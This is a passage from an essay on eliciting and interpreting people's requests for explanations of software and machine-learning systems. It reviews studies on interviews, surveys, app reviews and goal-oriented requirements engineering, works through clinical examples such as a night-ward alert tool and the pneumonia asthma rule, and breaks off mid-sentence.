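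Interviews produced far more needs per person than the survey did. Repetition explains little of the gap, because interviewees who saw the taxonomy late named 16.3 needs each and survey respondents named 2.5, even with repeats included. People typing alone into a form probably stop sooner than people talking to an interviewer.

The advantage of showing the taxonomy late is uncertain. The averages of 14.8 and 11.7 needs come from different groups of only nine people each, and the researchers ran no significance tests, so a couple of talkative interviewees could account for much of the difference. The late group averaged 10.7 needs each before seeing the taxonomy. Seeing it prompted another 37 needs in total and took about four more person-hours, or roughly nine needs an hour, compared with almost 13 an hour from the open questions. A team short of time might do better to interview more people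 with open questions alone, as long as new people keep raising new needs.

The taxonomy may be most useful as a reminder. Nobody in the nine open interviews mentioned privacy or security, even though the software manages personnel data. After seeing the taxonomy, those interviewees raised three such needs, and in the survey the number rose from one to four.

The three methods mostly identified different needs. Of the 133 needs from interviews with the late taxonomy, 105 appeared in neither the survey nor the focus group. Only about 30 of nearly 500 needs came from more than one method. Some of this difference may come from the coding, since one engineer did most of the classification and nobody measured whether a second would have agreed. But the survey's size helped it identify rare concerns. It was the only method that found needs about business matters, nine in all.

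Repeated mentions of a need show how common it is, although Klünder and colleagues treat them as redundancy, which they are for someone drawing up a list. One need came up 17 times in the survey, where people answered separately. That is much better evidence that a need is common than general agreement in a focus group, where members hear one another.

Only 277 of the 895 people who started the survey finished it. Many of the others left after the questions about their use of the software or after the introduction to explainability. The person-hours for the open questions are roughly 188 times the average completion time, so they exclude the time of everyone who gave up.

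These findings come from one company, with one focus group for each order of questions. The focus groups met in person while everyone else took part online, and the members of one group knew each other well. The personnel system was ordinary software, not a learned model. Interviews about a model that predicts sepsis might reveal different needs, and the methods might compare differently.

### Putting a concrete case before people

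People who are asked "Would you like an explanation of this?" will mostly say yes. *Identifying Explanation Needs* (Deters, Reinhardt and colleagues, 2025) describes a *why-not mentality*, in which people accept any explanation that seems to have no downside. In real use, explanations take time and attention and can add to stress. Open questions such as "What would you like explained?" avoid this problem but make people imagine what they might have wanted, which brings back hypothetical bias.

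One remedy is to ask about something that really happened. Droste and colleagues asked 84 people to name the three programs they had used most recently, then asked what had confused or frustrated them and what they still wanted to know. They asked about *anything* frustrating, because asking specifically about system behaviour would have produced more complaints about it. The answers contained 315 explanation needs. This approach depends on memory, so it probably misses small puzzles that people solved and forgot.

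Another remedy is to require some effort to see an explanation. In an earlier experiment that Deters and colleagues describe, researchers offered explanations at every point in a system and tracked which ones participants opened. The count reflects which explanations people wanted enough to interrupt their work. But someone has to write all the explanations first, which is impractical for a large system. Offering a choice might take less work. For example, a nurse could pick either an explanation of an alert or the tool's track record on the nurse's own ward, which would also help to distinguish a wish for reasons from a wish for validation.

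A concrete case also helps because people disagree about what an explanation is. In *Evaluating RE Practices for Explainability*, Habiba, Mauser and colleagues (2026) asked eight engineers and researchers at Daimler Truck to work out explanation requirements for Active Side Guard Assist, a system that watches for cyclists and pedestrians beside a truck. One of three groups used interviews, another brainstormed, and the third used task analysis, which breaks a job into steps and examines each one. The participants thought aloud as they worked.

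Participants interpreted "explanation" differently depending on their jobs. The brainstorming sessions drifted towards performance and safety, and a few people dominated them. The group doing task analysis struggled to say where in the work an explanation belonged. The vagueness persisted into later stages, when participants checking the requirements often discussed the wording instead of whether the explanations would help anyone.

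These are preliminary findings from groups of two or three, so they cannot show that one technique is worse than another. An interviewer can easily avoid the problem with the word "explanation" by asking instead what a driver would need to know when the truck brakes by itself. Habiba and colleagues count the drift towards safety as a failure to explore explainability, but it could be useful to someone looking for missing objectives, since it may show what the engineers cared about most. No drivers or cyclists took part, so the findings cannot show whether they cared about the same things.

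In *How Use Case Tables Enable the Elicitation of Explanation Needs*, Burgath, Vahlhaus and colleagues (2026) gave people written cases instead of relying on their memories. A use-case table lists, step by step, what a user does and how the software responds. Thirteen employees of Avacon Netz, a German electricity-grid company, read twelve of these tables and typed a note beside any step they wanted explained. Six tables described Microsoft Teams, which the employees already used in their daily work. The other six described Envilio, a program for designing electrical grids that the company had recently introduced.

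Without an interviewer, the employees named 153 needs in 40 to 50 minutes, or about 12 each. Klünder and colleagues' interviewees named about as many when they saw the taxonomy first. Burgath and colleagues' participants also saw it first. The employees named 105 needs for Envilio and 48 for Teams, although the Teams tables had more steps. Their familiarity with Teams may explain the difference, but so may the fact that Envilio is a more specialised program.

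Use-case tables are attractive mainly because a team could write them before building anything. This study did not test that, because both programs already existed. Some of the needs may come from reading the tables, for instance when a reader forgets an earlier step, and might never arise in use. The tables did not show the screen, and only one need concerned the user interface. They also describe what the designers expect to happen, so readers are unlikely to wonder how a model would perform with a scanner the designers never considered.

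Reading and watching probably complement each other. In an older usability study that Burgath and colleagues cite, 42 percent of the types of problem turned up only when experts read use cases, 34 percent only in a think-aloud test, and 24 percent in both.

### Reviews, tickets and logs

People also ask for explanations unprompted by researchers. Unterbusch, Sadeghi and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation Needs in App Reviews*, labelled 5,564 reviews of phone apps and found explanation needs in 285 of them, or 5.1 percent. Because the reviewers asked on their own initiative, neither hypothetical bias nor the why-not mentality is much of a concern. But Droste and colleagues point out that people mostly write reviews about problems large enough to make them angry, and Unterbusch and colleagues suspect that people who are less comfortable with technology write fewer reviews. App reviews also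 don't cover systems that aren't in app stores, such as the risk scores courts use.

With one useful review in about twenty, developers would like a program to find them. Unterbusch and colleagues trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to do this. They measured its success with an F-score, which combines precision (*P*, the share of flagged reviews that really contain a need) and recall (*R*, the share of reviews with a need that the program flags):

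$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P\,R}{\beta^2 P + R}$$

The number *β* sets how much more recall matters than precision. Unterbusch and colleagues chose 19.52, reasoning that a person would have to read about that many reviews to find one need for explanation. BERT scored 93 percent in repeated tests on held-out parts of the reviews used to develop it, and 86 percent on 486 reviews of four new apps.

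These scores are less impressive than they look, because with *β* this high they measure little except recall. Only 24 of the 486 new reviews contained a need, so a program that flagged every review would have a recall of 1 and a precision of about 0.05. The formula would give it 95 percent, even though someone would still have to read every review. BERT's 86 percent means that it found roughly seven in eight of the needs, but the score barely reflects false alarms. *Automating Explanation Need Management in App Reviews* (Obaidi, Deters and colleagues, 2025) reports that BERT produced many of them.

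Obaidi and colleagues applied a simpler filter, based on words and phrases, to 2,366 reviews of navigation apps from the German company Graphmasters. The filter marked 540 reviews as definitely or possibly containing a need for explanation. Two engineers then checked the reviews by hand and found such needs in 148, including any the filter had missed, so at most 27 percent of the marked reviews contained one.

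A current language model would very likely do better than either program, but it is hard to measure how much better when people disagree about the right answer. Two of Unterbusch and colleagues' annotators gave the same label to 95 percent of a sample of 485 reviews, but almost all of that agreement was on reviews in which neither saw a need for explanation. At least one annotator saw a need in 37 reviews, and both saw one in only 13 of these.

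Logs of what people do may show when they need an explanation but don't ask for one. Deters and colleagues asked 66 people what they had done when they needed something explained in software they had recently used. They used the answers to list 17 kinds of behaviour that a program could record, along with eight kinds of system event, such as a crash. People most often described going back and forth between screens or abandoning what they were doing.

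Such signs would catch some needs much better than others. Participants described a recognisable behaviour for 82 of 99 needs about how to do something, but for only one of 11 needs about privacy and security. Someone who worries about where their data goes may keep using the software as usual. The behaviours are also self-reported, and nobody has yet tested how often people go back and forth for other reasons.

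People who file support tickets expect a reply, so staff can ask them what prompted the question. But people usually file tickets late, after they have been stuck for a while.

With learned models, developers can also study overrides, the cases in which a professional rejects the model's output. An override doesn't show why the person rejected the output. A nurse may dismiss an alert because it is wrong, or because a doctor is already at the bedside. A short box for reasons would help distinguish these cases, if busy staff filled it in honestly. Override records also leave out every case in which someone accepted a bad recommendation without noticing.

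### What to write down

The record should begin with the person's exact words. A summary might reduce both "Why does it keep doing this?" and "Why did it flag her?" to "wants alerts explained", although the first sounds like a complaint about repeated false alarms and the second is about a single patient.

From interviews at IBM, Liao and colleagues identified five things that also affect what people ask: their motivation, their role and knowledge, the stage of use, the type of algorithm or data, and the decision at stake. People tended to ask about training data when they were new to a system and to ask "why" after a surprising result.

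Noting what the person would do with an answer also helps. A designer of a supply-chain tool told Liao and colleagues that when the system predicts a late delivery, "the reason is going to determine what their next action is". If the cause is bad weather, nothing will help, but a quick phone call might fix a smaller problem. A user who asks why a delivery will be late may therefore want to know what can still be changed, which a prediction of lateness does not include.

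To judge later whether a request points to a missing objective, a developer needs to know what the person had already seen. An invented entry might read: "Night nurse, surgical ward, third alert in an hour for the same patient. Said, 'Why does it keep doing this?' Had never seen any test results for the tool. Checked the patient, found nothing wrong, silenced the alert. Nobody else present." The entry takes a minute to write and leaves open whether the nurse needs better alerts, evidence from the ward or an explanation.

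Teams should also keep the answers of people who wanted no explanation and count everyone who had the chance to ask, so that they can work out how often a request comes up. Klünder and colleagues removed survey answers such as "I have no needs" as irrelevant, which raised the average number of needs per person and hid how many users were content.

Automatic summaries can remove useful evidence as well. In *Automatic Generation of Explainability Requirements and Software Explanations From User Reviews*, Obaidi, Droste and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT 3.5 summarise 58 reviews of the music app Spotify and write a requirement from each. Eight requirements engineers compared the results blind with versions written by people, and preferred the human version in 296 of 464 comparisons. ChatGPT 3.5 is now a very old model, and a newer one would probably do better.

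The instructions would cause problems even for a perfect model, because they told ChatGPT to remove emotions and opinions and to use the sentence structure "The system must explain". If a listener asked why the app kept recommending songs they hated, ChatGPT would write a requirement to explain the recommendations, when the listener may have wanted better ones.

### Classifying the requests last

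Sorting requests into categories makes a large collection manageable. Of the 315 needs that Droste and colleagues collected, half were about interaction, 30 percent about system behaviour, 9 percent about domain knowledge, 7 percent about privacy and security, and 3.5 percent about the user interface. Only 15 needs, or about 5 percent, concerned an algorithm and its outputs, the usual subject of research on explainable AI. Most of the programs were everyday ones such as messengers and email, so the share of needs about algorithms would presumably be higher for a system that mainly makes predictions.

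Unterbusch and colleagues' categories are more useful for finding faults. They separate reviews where the only problem is a lack of knowledge from those where the writer is mainly unhappy about something else, such as an error or an unwelcome change. The second kind made up 48 percent of the needs they found, and an explanation alone cannot solve the underlying problem in these cases. Klünder and colleagues likewise put about a sixth of the survey's needs in a category for missing features.

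Many requests do not fit neatly into one category. Obaidi, Herrmann and Schneider (2026), in *Developing and Refining a Multidimensional Taxonomy of Explanation Needs in App Reviews*, give the example "Why was the offline mode removed after the latest update?", which is about a feature, a change and a moment in time. They therefore give each need four labels, covering its timing, any unexpected behaviour, the feature and the part of the system. In a test on 104 reviews, two raters agreed on 75 percent of the individual labels, but on all four labels for only 34 percent of the reviews. That is close to the 32 percent expected if disagreements on each label were independent. Agreement in ordinary use might be higher, because the researchers chose the reviews deliberately rather than at random and used the disagreements to refine their categories.

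Sipos and colleagues had similar trouble with the question bank. They often matched the same remark to both "How does the system make predictions?" and "What is the system's overall logic?", and spent a lot of time telling such questions apart. They recommend that a team agree on what each question means for its own system before using the bank.

Classifying requests too early can also predetermine the response. *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (Liao, Pribić and colleagues, 2021) matches types of user question to techniques that can answer them, and demonstrates the process on a tool for predicting adverse events in healthcare. This is useful once a team knows that people need an explanation. But a team that starts with this matching will answer every "why" question with an explanation technique, even when the person asking needed a more reliable model.

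Droste and colleagues' taxonomy has five main categories, and none of them covers fairness or reliability in a new place. "Why did it rate my application so low?" would count as a question about system behaviour whether the applicant suspects discrimination, has spotted a wrong address or only wants to know how to do better next time. The category can still help send the question to the right department. At Graphmasters, a system based on an extended version of the taxonomy picked the correct team 79 percent of the time. But to find out what the applicant needs, someone has to reread the original question and, if possible, ask the applicant.

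## How to find the missing objective behind a request

Suppose an applicant asks, "Why did it rate my application so low?" When an interviewer asks what prompted the question, the applicant may answer, "I want to understand it", which only repeats the request. The interviewer needs follow-up questions that lead to something a developer can check. Goal-oriented requirements engineering is a good source of these questions because its practitioners work out what people are trying to achieve before deriving what the software must do.

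### Asking why

Axel van Lamsweerde's survey *Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering* (2001) defines a goal as an objective that a system should achieve. A railway's goals range from broad ones, such as serving more passengers, to technical ones, such as delivering an acceleration command on time. Asking why someone wants a thing leads to a broader goal, and asking how to achieve it leads to narrower ones. In KAOS, a method van Lamsweerde's group developed, analysts build a diagram of goals from the answers.

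Van Lamsweerde demonstrates KAOS on a train-control system for the San Francisco Bay Area. One of the first goals listed was that a train must never enter a closed gate. Asking why led the analysts to a broader goal, that no train should be on a switch (a movable section of track) set in the wrong position. Obeying the gates achieves this only if the gates close whenever a switch is wrong, so asking why also revealed a second rule that was missing from the list. A request for an explanation may likewise be one narrow demand among several that would serve the same goal, and the others may matter more.

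*Laddering* is a structured way to ask why. An interviewer asks why something a person mentioned matters to them, then asks the same about each answer. Corbridge, Rugg and colleagues, in *Laddering*, trace the technique to the repertory grid, a psychological method for mapping how a person sorts and compares things. Rugg, Eva and colleagues (2002), in *Eliciting information about organizational culture via laddering*, consider it particularly suitable for finding out about goals.

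*The laddering technique*, a set of teaching slides, gives the example of a hospital nurse learning a new computer system who cared about how good the teacher was. When the interviewer kept asking why, the nurse explained that a good teacher would cover the basic functions, that knowing these would make the nurse confident with the system, and that a confident nurse could do the job properly and give patients the best possible care.

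The last answer is true of almost everything a hospital buys, so it gives a developer nothing to check. The answer about confidence is more useful because there are several ways to build confidence, including better training and simpler software. An interviewer can stop asking why once the next answer would apply to any tool in the hospital. It then makes sense to go back one step and ask what besides an explanation would serve that goal.

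AQR's *Laddering*, a glossary entry from a British association of qualitative researchers, warns that the technique can be very intrusive and stressful. A person whom a bank has just refused a loan may not want to be asked "why" four times in a row. "What would you do if you knew?" is gentler and often gets the same information. People questioned repeatedly may also invent reasons, so an interviewer should compare their answers with what they did.

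### From a complaint to a number

The night nurse in the earlier example asked "Why does it keep doing this?" after the third alert in an hour for a patient who seemed fine. Suppose an interviewer talks to the nurse the next morning. The answers and figures that follow are invented.

1. The nurse wants to know why the alerts keep coming. Why? "Because I have to decide whether to go back to her."
2. Why is that hard? "Every time I check on her, I leave eleven other patients."
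3. The goal is therefore that nurses reach patients who are getting worse without neglecting the rest.

Asking how to achieve this goal leads to narrower goals. The tool must raise an alert for most patients who are getting worse, and its false alerts must not take up more time than the ward can spare. Someone must also respond to the alerts.

The ward logged 400 night-time alerts in four weeks. Forty came before a real deterioration, each in a different patient, and 360 were false. Checking on a patient takes five minutes, so the false alerts took up 30 hours, or about 64 minutes a night. The ward manager could accept 20 minutes a night, which allows for 112 false alerts in four weeks. The doctors could accept a few more missed patients, as long as the tool still catches at least 36 of the 40 it catches now.

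The nurse's question is now a condition that a developer can test on the same four weeks of records. A new version of the tool must raise no more than 112 false alerts and catch at least 36 of the 40 patients. Meeting this condition would hardly change the tool's average error. If the ward has 24 patients and the tool scores each of them every 15 minutes for ten hours a night, it makes 26,880 predictions in four weeks. The 360 false alerts are only 1.3 percent of these, so reducing them to 112 would lower the error rate by less than one percentage point.

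In KAOS, analysts keep dividing goals until each one is the job of a single person, device or program. If the job falls to the new software, they call the goal a requirement. If it falls to anyone or anything else, they call it an assumption, because the software cannot enforce it. "The tool raises no more than 112 false alerts" is a requirement, while "a nurse responds within ten minutes" is an assumption. Van Lamsweerde gives a test of whether the list is complete:

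$$\text{requirements},\ \text{assumptions},\ \text{facts about the setting} \models \text{goal}$$

The symbol ⊨ means that if everything on the left is true, the goal must be achieved. The statements on the left must also be consistent with one another. A model's score measures only how well it meets the requirements, so a ward can miss its goal because an assumption is false, and retraining the model would not help.

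Van Lamsweerde and Letier, in *Handling Obstacles in Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering* (2000), add a third question, about what could prevent a goal from being achieved. They point out that first drafts of goals are usually too ideal. For example, an alarm that should sound whenever something is abnormal may fail because data is missing, a device has broken or someone has deliberately turned it off. They call such a condition an obstacle if it can occur and would rule out the goal. They also show how to make a goal more precise, turning "promptly" sending an ambulance into a rule that within three minutes the service must mobilise an ambulance that can reach the scene within 11 minutes.

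The night ward has at least three obstacles. A loose sensor may set off false alerts whatever the model does. Nurses who no longer trust the tool may silence its alerts, so the tool could meet its condition while nobody checks on the patients. A nurse may also respond to an alert and treat the patient in time to prevent the deterioration, in which case a useful alert is logged as false. A doctor could review a sample of the 360 false alerts to see how often this happened. If it was common, the developers would need a better definition of a false alert before trying to reduce the number.

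### Tasks, objectives and goals

People who want an explanation often say it would help them trust the system. In *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021) separate long-term goals like this from more immediate needs. Their scheme has two long-term goals at the top, understanding the model and building trust in it, then seven shorter-term objectives, then five tasks that a person can carry out directly. They used it to classify 58 papers on interpretable machine learning. At least two researchers read each paper, and a paper could count under several objectives.

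| Objective | Papers out of 58 |
|---|---|
| Debug or improve the model | 21 |
| Justify actions based on its output | 21 |
| Comply with standards or regulations | 17 |
| Decide how to act on its output | 13 |
| Learn about a subject | 10 |
| Contest a decision | 7 |
| Understand how one's data is used | 6 |

The five tasks are assessing how reliable a prediction is, detecting mistaken or discriminatory behaviour, seeing what information the model uses, seeing how different factors affect its output, and learning its strengths and limits. One task can serve several objectives. For example, someone may look for discrimination to contest a decision or to decide whether to act on a prediction. People mostly ask about the task, as in "Which factors did it use?", and a developer cannot tell the objective from the task alone. An auditor who asks about factors may want to know whether the model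 uses any that the law forbids, while a scientist may want ideas about what causes a disease.

Suresh and colleagues also warn against using people's jobs to infer what they need. A patient or a campaigner may be the first to notice that a system has gone wrong, though researchers usually treat debugging as a task for developers.

The counts reflect what researchers write about, which may differ from what people ask for. Suresh and colleagues found that papers on contesting decisions and on the use of personal data mostly made the legal case for these things rather than developing methods for them. The low counts for both topics are therefore weak evidence that few people want them. The scheme's categories fitted the 58 papers well, as expected, because some of those papers had helped to shape it.

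The top level of the scheme is less useful for finding missing objectives. Suresh and colleagues acknowledge that trust and understanding are hard to define and that nobody can achieve them directly. A KAOS analyst would ask why again, or ask what the person needs to trust the model to do. A doctor might say "to notice when a child's heart is about to stop", and a developer can test whether the model does this.

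Some precise definitions of explainability help a team say exactly what a person asked for but omit the same step, finding out what the explanation is for. *A Means-End Account of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes the field's aim as providing instruments that explain a given topic to a given stakeholder. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026) likewise defines explainability relative to a target group, a context and the thing to explain.

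### Having a property and being able to tell

Suppose the applicant's answers lead to fairness. The developers still don't know whether the lending model is unfair or whether it is fair and the applicant has no way of knowing. Langer, Oster and colleagues (2021), in *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?*, call these the substantial and the epistemic side of a need. The need for fairness is substantially satisfied if the system is fair enough, and epistemically satisfied if the stakeholder is in a position to judge how fair it is. The same distinction applies to safety, robustness and other properties, and it determines what the developers should do:

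| | The stakeholder can tell | The stakeholder cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| **The system has the property** | Nothing | Supply evidence |
| **The system lacks the property** | Change the system | Test the system, change it and show the new results |

The two stakeholders in the right-hand column are likely to make the same request, because neither can see whether the model has the property. Unless someone has already measured the property, developers therefore have to measure it before deciding what to do. If they skip this step, they may give the applicant an explanation that makes an unfair model seem fair. They may also spend time and money retraining a model that was already fair, and the applicant still won't be able to tell whether it is.

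Langer and colleagues argue that explanations can help people judge whether a system has any given property, but can only sometimes help give it that property. Explanations can increase user autonomy, because someone who understands a recommendation can decide more freely whether to follow it. They can also make a system a little easier to use, but major usability flaws may require a redesign. With ethical standards, an explanation can at most reveal a fault that someone then has to fix.

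Even the more modest claim had little evidence behind it. Langer and colleagues reviewed more than 100 publications that say explanations help satisfy people's needs, and listed 29 such needs. Of the 34 papers they cite for fairness, 31 did not investigate the claim empirically. Neither did any of the four they cite for robustness.

### Eight possible diagnoses

A request can lead to at least eight different findings, and the table has a question for telling each one apart from the rest. An interviewer can ask the person who made the request some of these questions, but developers will have to answer others from their own records.

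| Finding | Distinguishing question | First step if the answer is yes |
|---|---|---|
| Missing evidence | Would good results from the person's own setting settle the matter? | Find the results or run the study |
| Missing product feature | Would the request go away if the software could do one more thing, with the same predictions? | Tell the product team |
| Procedural claim | Would the person still want reasons if someone proved that the decision was correct? | Give reasons and a way to contest the decision |
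| Absent input | Does the person know something relevant about the case that the model never receives? | Record it and test whether it improves predictions |
| Unrepresentative data | Does the problem arise mainly with people, places or equipment that were rare in training? | Measure errors there and collect more cases |
| Proxy label | Would the person object even to perfect predictions of the recorded label, because it stands in for something else? | Compare the label with what matters |
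| Unknown trade-off | Would fixing the problem make something else worse, with no agreement on how much worse is acceptable? | Show the options to the people affected |
| Unmeasured objective | With the same average score, would different mistakes or different effects on people satisfy the person? | Define the property and test for it |

The first three questions are worth asking early because their remedies don't require changing the model. But a yes to the first question is provisional. A doctor may say that good results from the local hospital would be enough, but the results may turn out to be bad. The developers must then use the rest of the table to work out why.

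The applicant's question could lead to several of these findings. If the applicant says, "I've paid my rent on time for ten years and nobody asked me about it", that suggests a missing input. If the applicant says, "It only learned whom you turned down before, not who would have paid you back", the label is probably a proxy. An applicant who says, "I accept that I can't afford it, but you still owe me an answer", is making a procedural claim.

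One request can also have several causes. A model may make more mistakes about recent immigrants because few of them appear in the training data and because its inputs leave out their credit history from abroad. Collecting more cases would help with the first problem but not the second. Adding foreign credit history might help immediately if enough past records include it for the model to learn from.

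The questions are hypothetical, so people may answer them wrongly. For example, someone who expects a validation study to reassure them may still ask the same question after seeing one. The safest way to confirm a diagnosis is to make the easiest change it suggests and see whether the requests stop, while checking that people haven't just given up asking. Nobody has tested whether two analysts using this table would reach the same diagnoses.

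Missing features are common enough to deserve their own row. In the personnel-software study, Klünder and colleagues put 4 to 22 percent of the distinct explanation needs in this category. Both extremes come from the focus groups and rest on very few needs (one of 23 and six of 27). The share was 7 to 13 percent in the interviews and 15 to 16 percent in the much larger survey.

When asked what they wanted explained, some of these people said they wanted the software to do something it couldn't. An engineer who treated every answer as a request for an explanation could have written dozens of explanations for features that did not exist. The share of each kind of answer might be different for a system built around a learned model, where users may find fewer functions missing and more predictions to question.

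### Ten clinicians in Toronto

*What Clinicians Want* (Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues, 2019) reports on interviews with ten clinicians at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto, six from intensive care and four from the emergency department. Half had finished their specialist training. Each interview lasted 45 to 60 minutes and included an imaginary case. In the intensive-care case, the clinician received an alarm that a patient's heart was likely to stop within minutes, although they had not suspected it. In the emergency case, the clinician saw a patient who looked well but whom a model had ranked as high-risk.

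The clinicians saw explanations mainly as a way to justify their decisions to patients and colleagues, one of the seven objectives that Suresh and colleagues list. The diagnostic table suggests what some of their more specific requests may have been about. In the following table, "stated" marks links that Tonekaboni and colleagues make themselves, and "inferred" marks further interpretations of what they report.

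| What clinicians wanted | What may be missing | Finding | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A certainty score | Calibration, so that stated probabilities match how often events occur | Unmeasured objective | Stated |
| Relief from alarm fatigue | Calibration | Unmeasured objective | Stated |
| Relief from alarm fatigue | A limit on the cost of false alarms | Unknown trade-off | Inferred |
| The variables behind a prediction | Agreement with medical evidence | Unmeasured objective | Stated |
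| The variables behind a prediction | Patient history that the model never received | Absent input | Gap stated, remedy inferred |
| Similar past patients | What treatment would achieve | Unmeasured objective | Inferred |
| Repeated success with their own patients | Results from their own unit | Missing evidence | Inferred |

The study itself speaks of explanations and technical challenges, so the labels in the third column are an interpretation throughout.

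The request for a certainty score is hard to interpret because the imaginary intensive-care tool already gave a probability of cardiac arrest. Clinicians who also wanted a certainty score may have wanted to know whether to believe that probability. If so, evidence that the model had passed a calibration test might be enough for them.

Many of the clinicians worried about alarm fatigue, the annoyance and inattention that come from too many prompts. Tonekaboni and colleagues conclude that calibrating complex models is an important technical challenge, but even a perfectly calibrated model can produce far too many alarms. If it raises an alarm for every patient it gives a 10 percent risk of cardiac arrest, nine in ten of those alarms will be false. Someone has to decide how many false alarms are worth accepting to catch one more cardiac arrest. A junior emergency clinician came close to this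 point, saying that clinicians need to understand how a model makes predictions so that they can give feedback on conditions that affect "the false positive rate".

Some clinicians suggested showing results only when the model was very certain. This would reduce alarms, but it would also withhold results for at-risk patients when the model was less certain. The clinicians may have been willing to accept that, but the study does not report how many missed cases they would tolerate.

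All ten clinicians wanted to see clinically relevant variables that fit current medical evidence, though only three in intensive care and one in emergency medicine brought up the variables behind a prediction. A developer could test whether a model fits the evidence by changing one fact about a patient and checking whether the predicted risk moves in the direction the evidence suggests. If it doesn't, the developer would need to investigate, because the model might have found a real pattern in the records that is dangerous to act on, such as the low predicted risk for asthmatics with pneumonia. Passing the test would show only that the model agrees with what doctors already believe about the facts the developer chose to change.

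The same request could point to a missing input. The clinicians wanted to know when a model had not used a particular part of a patient's history, and they would accept lower accuracy if they understood the reason for it. Tonekaboni and colleagues treat such omissions as something to disclose. Developers could also ask which missing facts come up most often and try adding them to the model. A list of variables would help with this even if the clinicians never looked at it again.

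The interest in similar patients may be the most revealing. Intensive-care and emergency clinicians had little time to compare similar patients, but some were curious about what doctors had done for them and how those treatments turned out. A model that only predicts cardiac arrest cannot answer this. A handful of similar patients cannot either, because doctors may have chosen the treatments for reasons that also affected the outcomes. These clinicians seem to have wanted advice on what to do. Providing it would require a model of treatment effects and evidence that following the model's advice helps patients.

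It is hard to tell from the interviews how much any of this mattered to the clinicians. The interviewers asked whether it would help to know the model's confidence, see the most influential measurements, or have examples of similar patients, and people tend to say yes to such questions. All ten clinicians were also familiar with machine-learning tools, and none had used the tools in the scenarios. The requests are worth investigating in a real unit, but they don't show how often clinicians there would make them.

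### When goals conflict

The tool may be unable to satisfy both the nurses and the doctors on the night ward. Suppose a stricter setting reduces the 400 alerts to 120, of which 30 are correct. The 90 false alerts are within the nurses' limit of 112, but the tool catches only 30 patients, and the doctors want at least 36. If no other setting meets both conditions, the two groups' needs conflict, which neither group could have discovered by thinking only about its own.

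Van Lamsweerde's train example contains a similar conflict. For safety, the speed that the system commands may exceed the train's actual speed by at most a margin that depends on the distance to the next obstacle. For a smooth ride, the commanded speed must be more than 7 miles per hour above the actual speed. The two rules conflict when the safety margin is 7 miles per hour or less. The solution is to keep the safety rule and suspend the smoothness rule only in that situation.

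The ward could do something similar. The nurse complained about repeated alerts for a patient they had already checked. If 250 of the 360 false alerts are of this kind, the tool could stay silent for an hour after a nurse records a check, unless the patient's readings get worse. That would leave 110 false alerts, just within the limit, and the developers wouldn't have to retrain the model. They would still have to confirm that the tool catches at least 36 of the 40 patients.

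Other conflicts arise because people ask the same question for different reasons. In *Stakeholders in Explainable AI*, Preece, Harborne and colleagues (2018) distinguish developers, theorists, ethicists and users by what they mean when they ask an AI system "Why?". They suggest that developers and theorists mostly want to know whether the system is "built right", while ethicists and users are more concerned with whether it is the right system. A developer may answer a loan applicant's question about a lending model by showing that the code works as designed, even though the applicant objects to the design.

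Preece and colleagues count a company's clients as users, along with its director and the staff who operate the tool. These people have unequal power to get what they want. Van Lamsweerde describes a negotiation process that starts by identifying all the stakeholders and their goals, then records the conflicts and risks before anyone tries to reach an agreement. If the clients are left out at the start, the others may easily reach an agreement that harms them.

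Some goals may not deserve to be met. Langer and colleagues give the example of a driver who wants a self-driving car to put the driver's survival first in a crash, which may be neither morally nor legally justifiable. In another example, people ask why they scored badly on a test for job applicants, but a full answer might let later applicants cheat. A team that rejects a request for a full answer may still be able to give some reasons, and it should write down why it withheld the rest.

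In *How to choose an Explainability Method?*, Vermeire, Laugel and colleagues (2021) propose a card for recording needs. It covers the setting, the stakeholder's role and background, what the stakeholder wants to learn, and any constraints on the explanation. They found no general rule for matching needs to explanation methods, because one method can serve several needs and one need can depend on several features of a method. They therefore advise teams to document the reasons for each choice and its disadvantages. The card is for choosing an explanation, so a team looking for missing objectives would need to add the goal behind each request and the condition for meeting it.

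For conflicts, the record should also show who holds each goal, when the goals become incompatible and who made the decision. An invented entry for the ward might read: "Nurses want no more than 112 false alerts in four weeks. Doctors want the model to catch at least 36 of 40 patients. No setting of the current model does both. The doctors' condition takes priority. Alerts will pause for an hour after a recorded check unless readings worsen. The ward manager and the senior doctor made this decision without consulting patients. It will be reviewed after four weeks."

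Van Lamsweerde observes that broad goals change less often than the requirements that serve them. A new model may make the one-hour pause unnecessary, but nurses will still have to reach the patients who need them. If the entry records only the rule about pausing alerts, a later developer may keep it long after the reason for it is gone.

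## Three clinical systems and what their objectives left out

Three medical systems show how people have found missing objectives in practice. One predicted deaths from pneumonia, one chose patients for extra care, and one warns doctors about sepsis. All three did well at what their developers trained them to predict, so nobody could tell from their scores that anything was missing.

### The asthma rule

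In the mid-1990s, a multi-institution project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die. Hospitals could then admit the high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients, which costs less and is often safer for them. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the project.

The most accurate models were neural networks, whose calculations are too complicated for a person to follow. The researchers measured how well each model ranked patients who died above patients who survived. On one dataset, a neural network scored 0.86 and logistic regression, a kind of linear model, scored 0.77. On another, the difference was only about 0.02. The researchers nevertheless judged the networks too risky for real patients and chose logistic regression.

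Their worry came from a different program, which was less accurate than the networks but learned rules that people could read. One rule was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying than pneumonia patients in general. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which reduced their risk to below the average. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have withdrawn the care that kept these patients alive.

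The researchers found the asthma rule in the output of a rule-learning program and reasoned that the neural networks must have learned it too. They could have dealt with asthma, for example by removing it from the inputs or leaving asthma patients out of the training data, but they couldn't tell what else the networks had learned. If pregnant women with pneumonia also got aggressive treatment, for example, a network might recommend sending them home. Logistic regression had made the same mistake about asthma, but the researchers could see and change the weight it gave to asthma.

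Lipton starts from a request for explanation and infers a gap in the objective. In this case, the researchers had already found a gap when they insisted on a model they could read. Their demand was better evidence of further gaps than most such requests are, because they knew that one dangerous pattern had not shown up in a good score.

### Risk with and without intensive care

A hospital deciding whom to admit needs to know how likely patients are to die without intensive care. Its records show how likely they were to die with the care that doctors usually gave them. Suppose, in an invented example, that 90 out of 100 asthma patients with pneumonia get intensive care and 5 percent of them die. The other 10 do not get it, and 30 percent of them die. The death rate in the records is then

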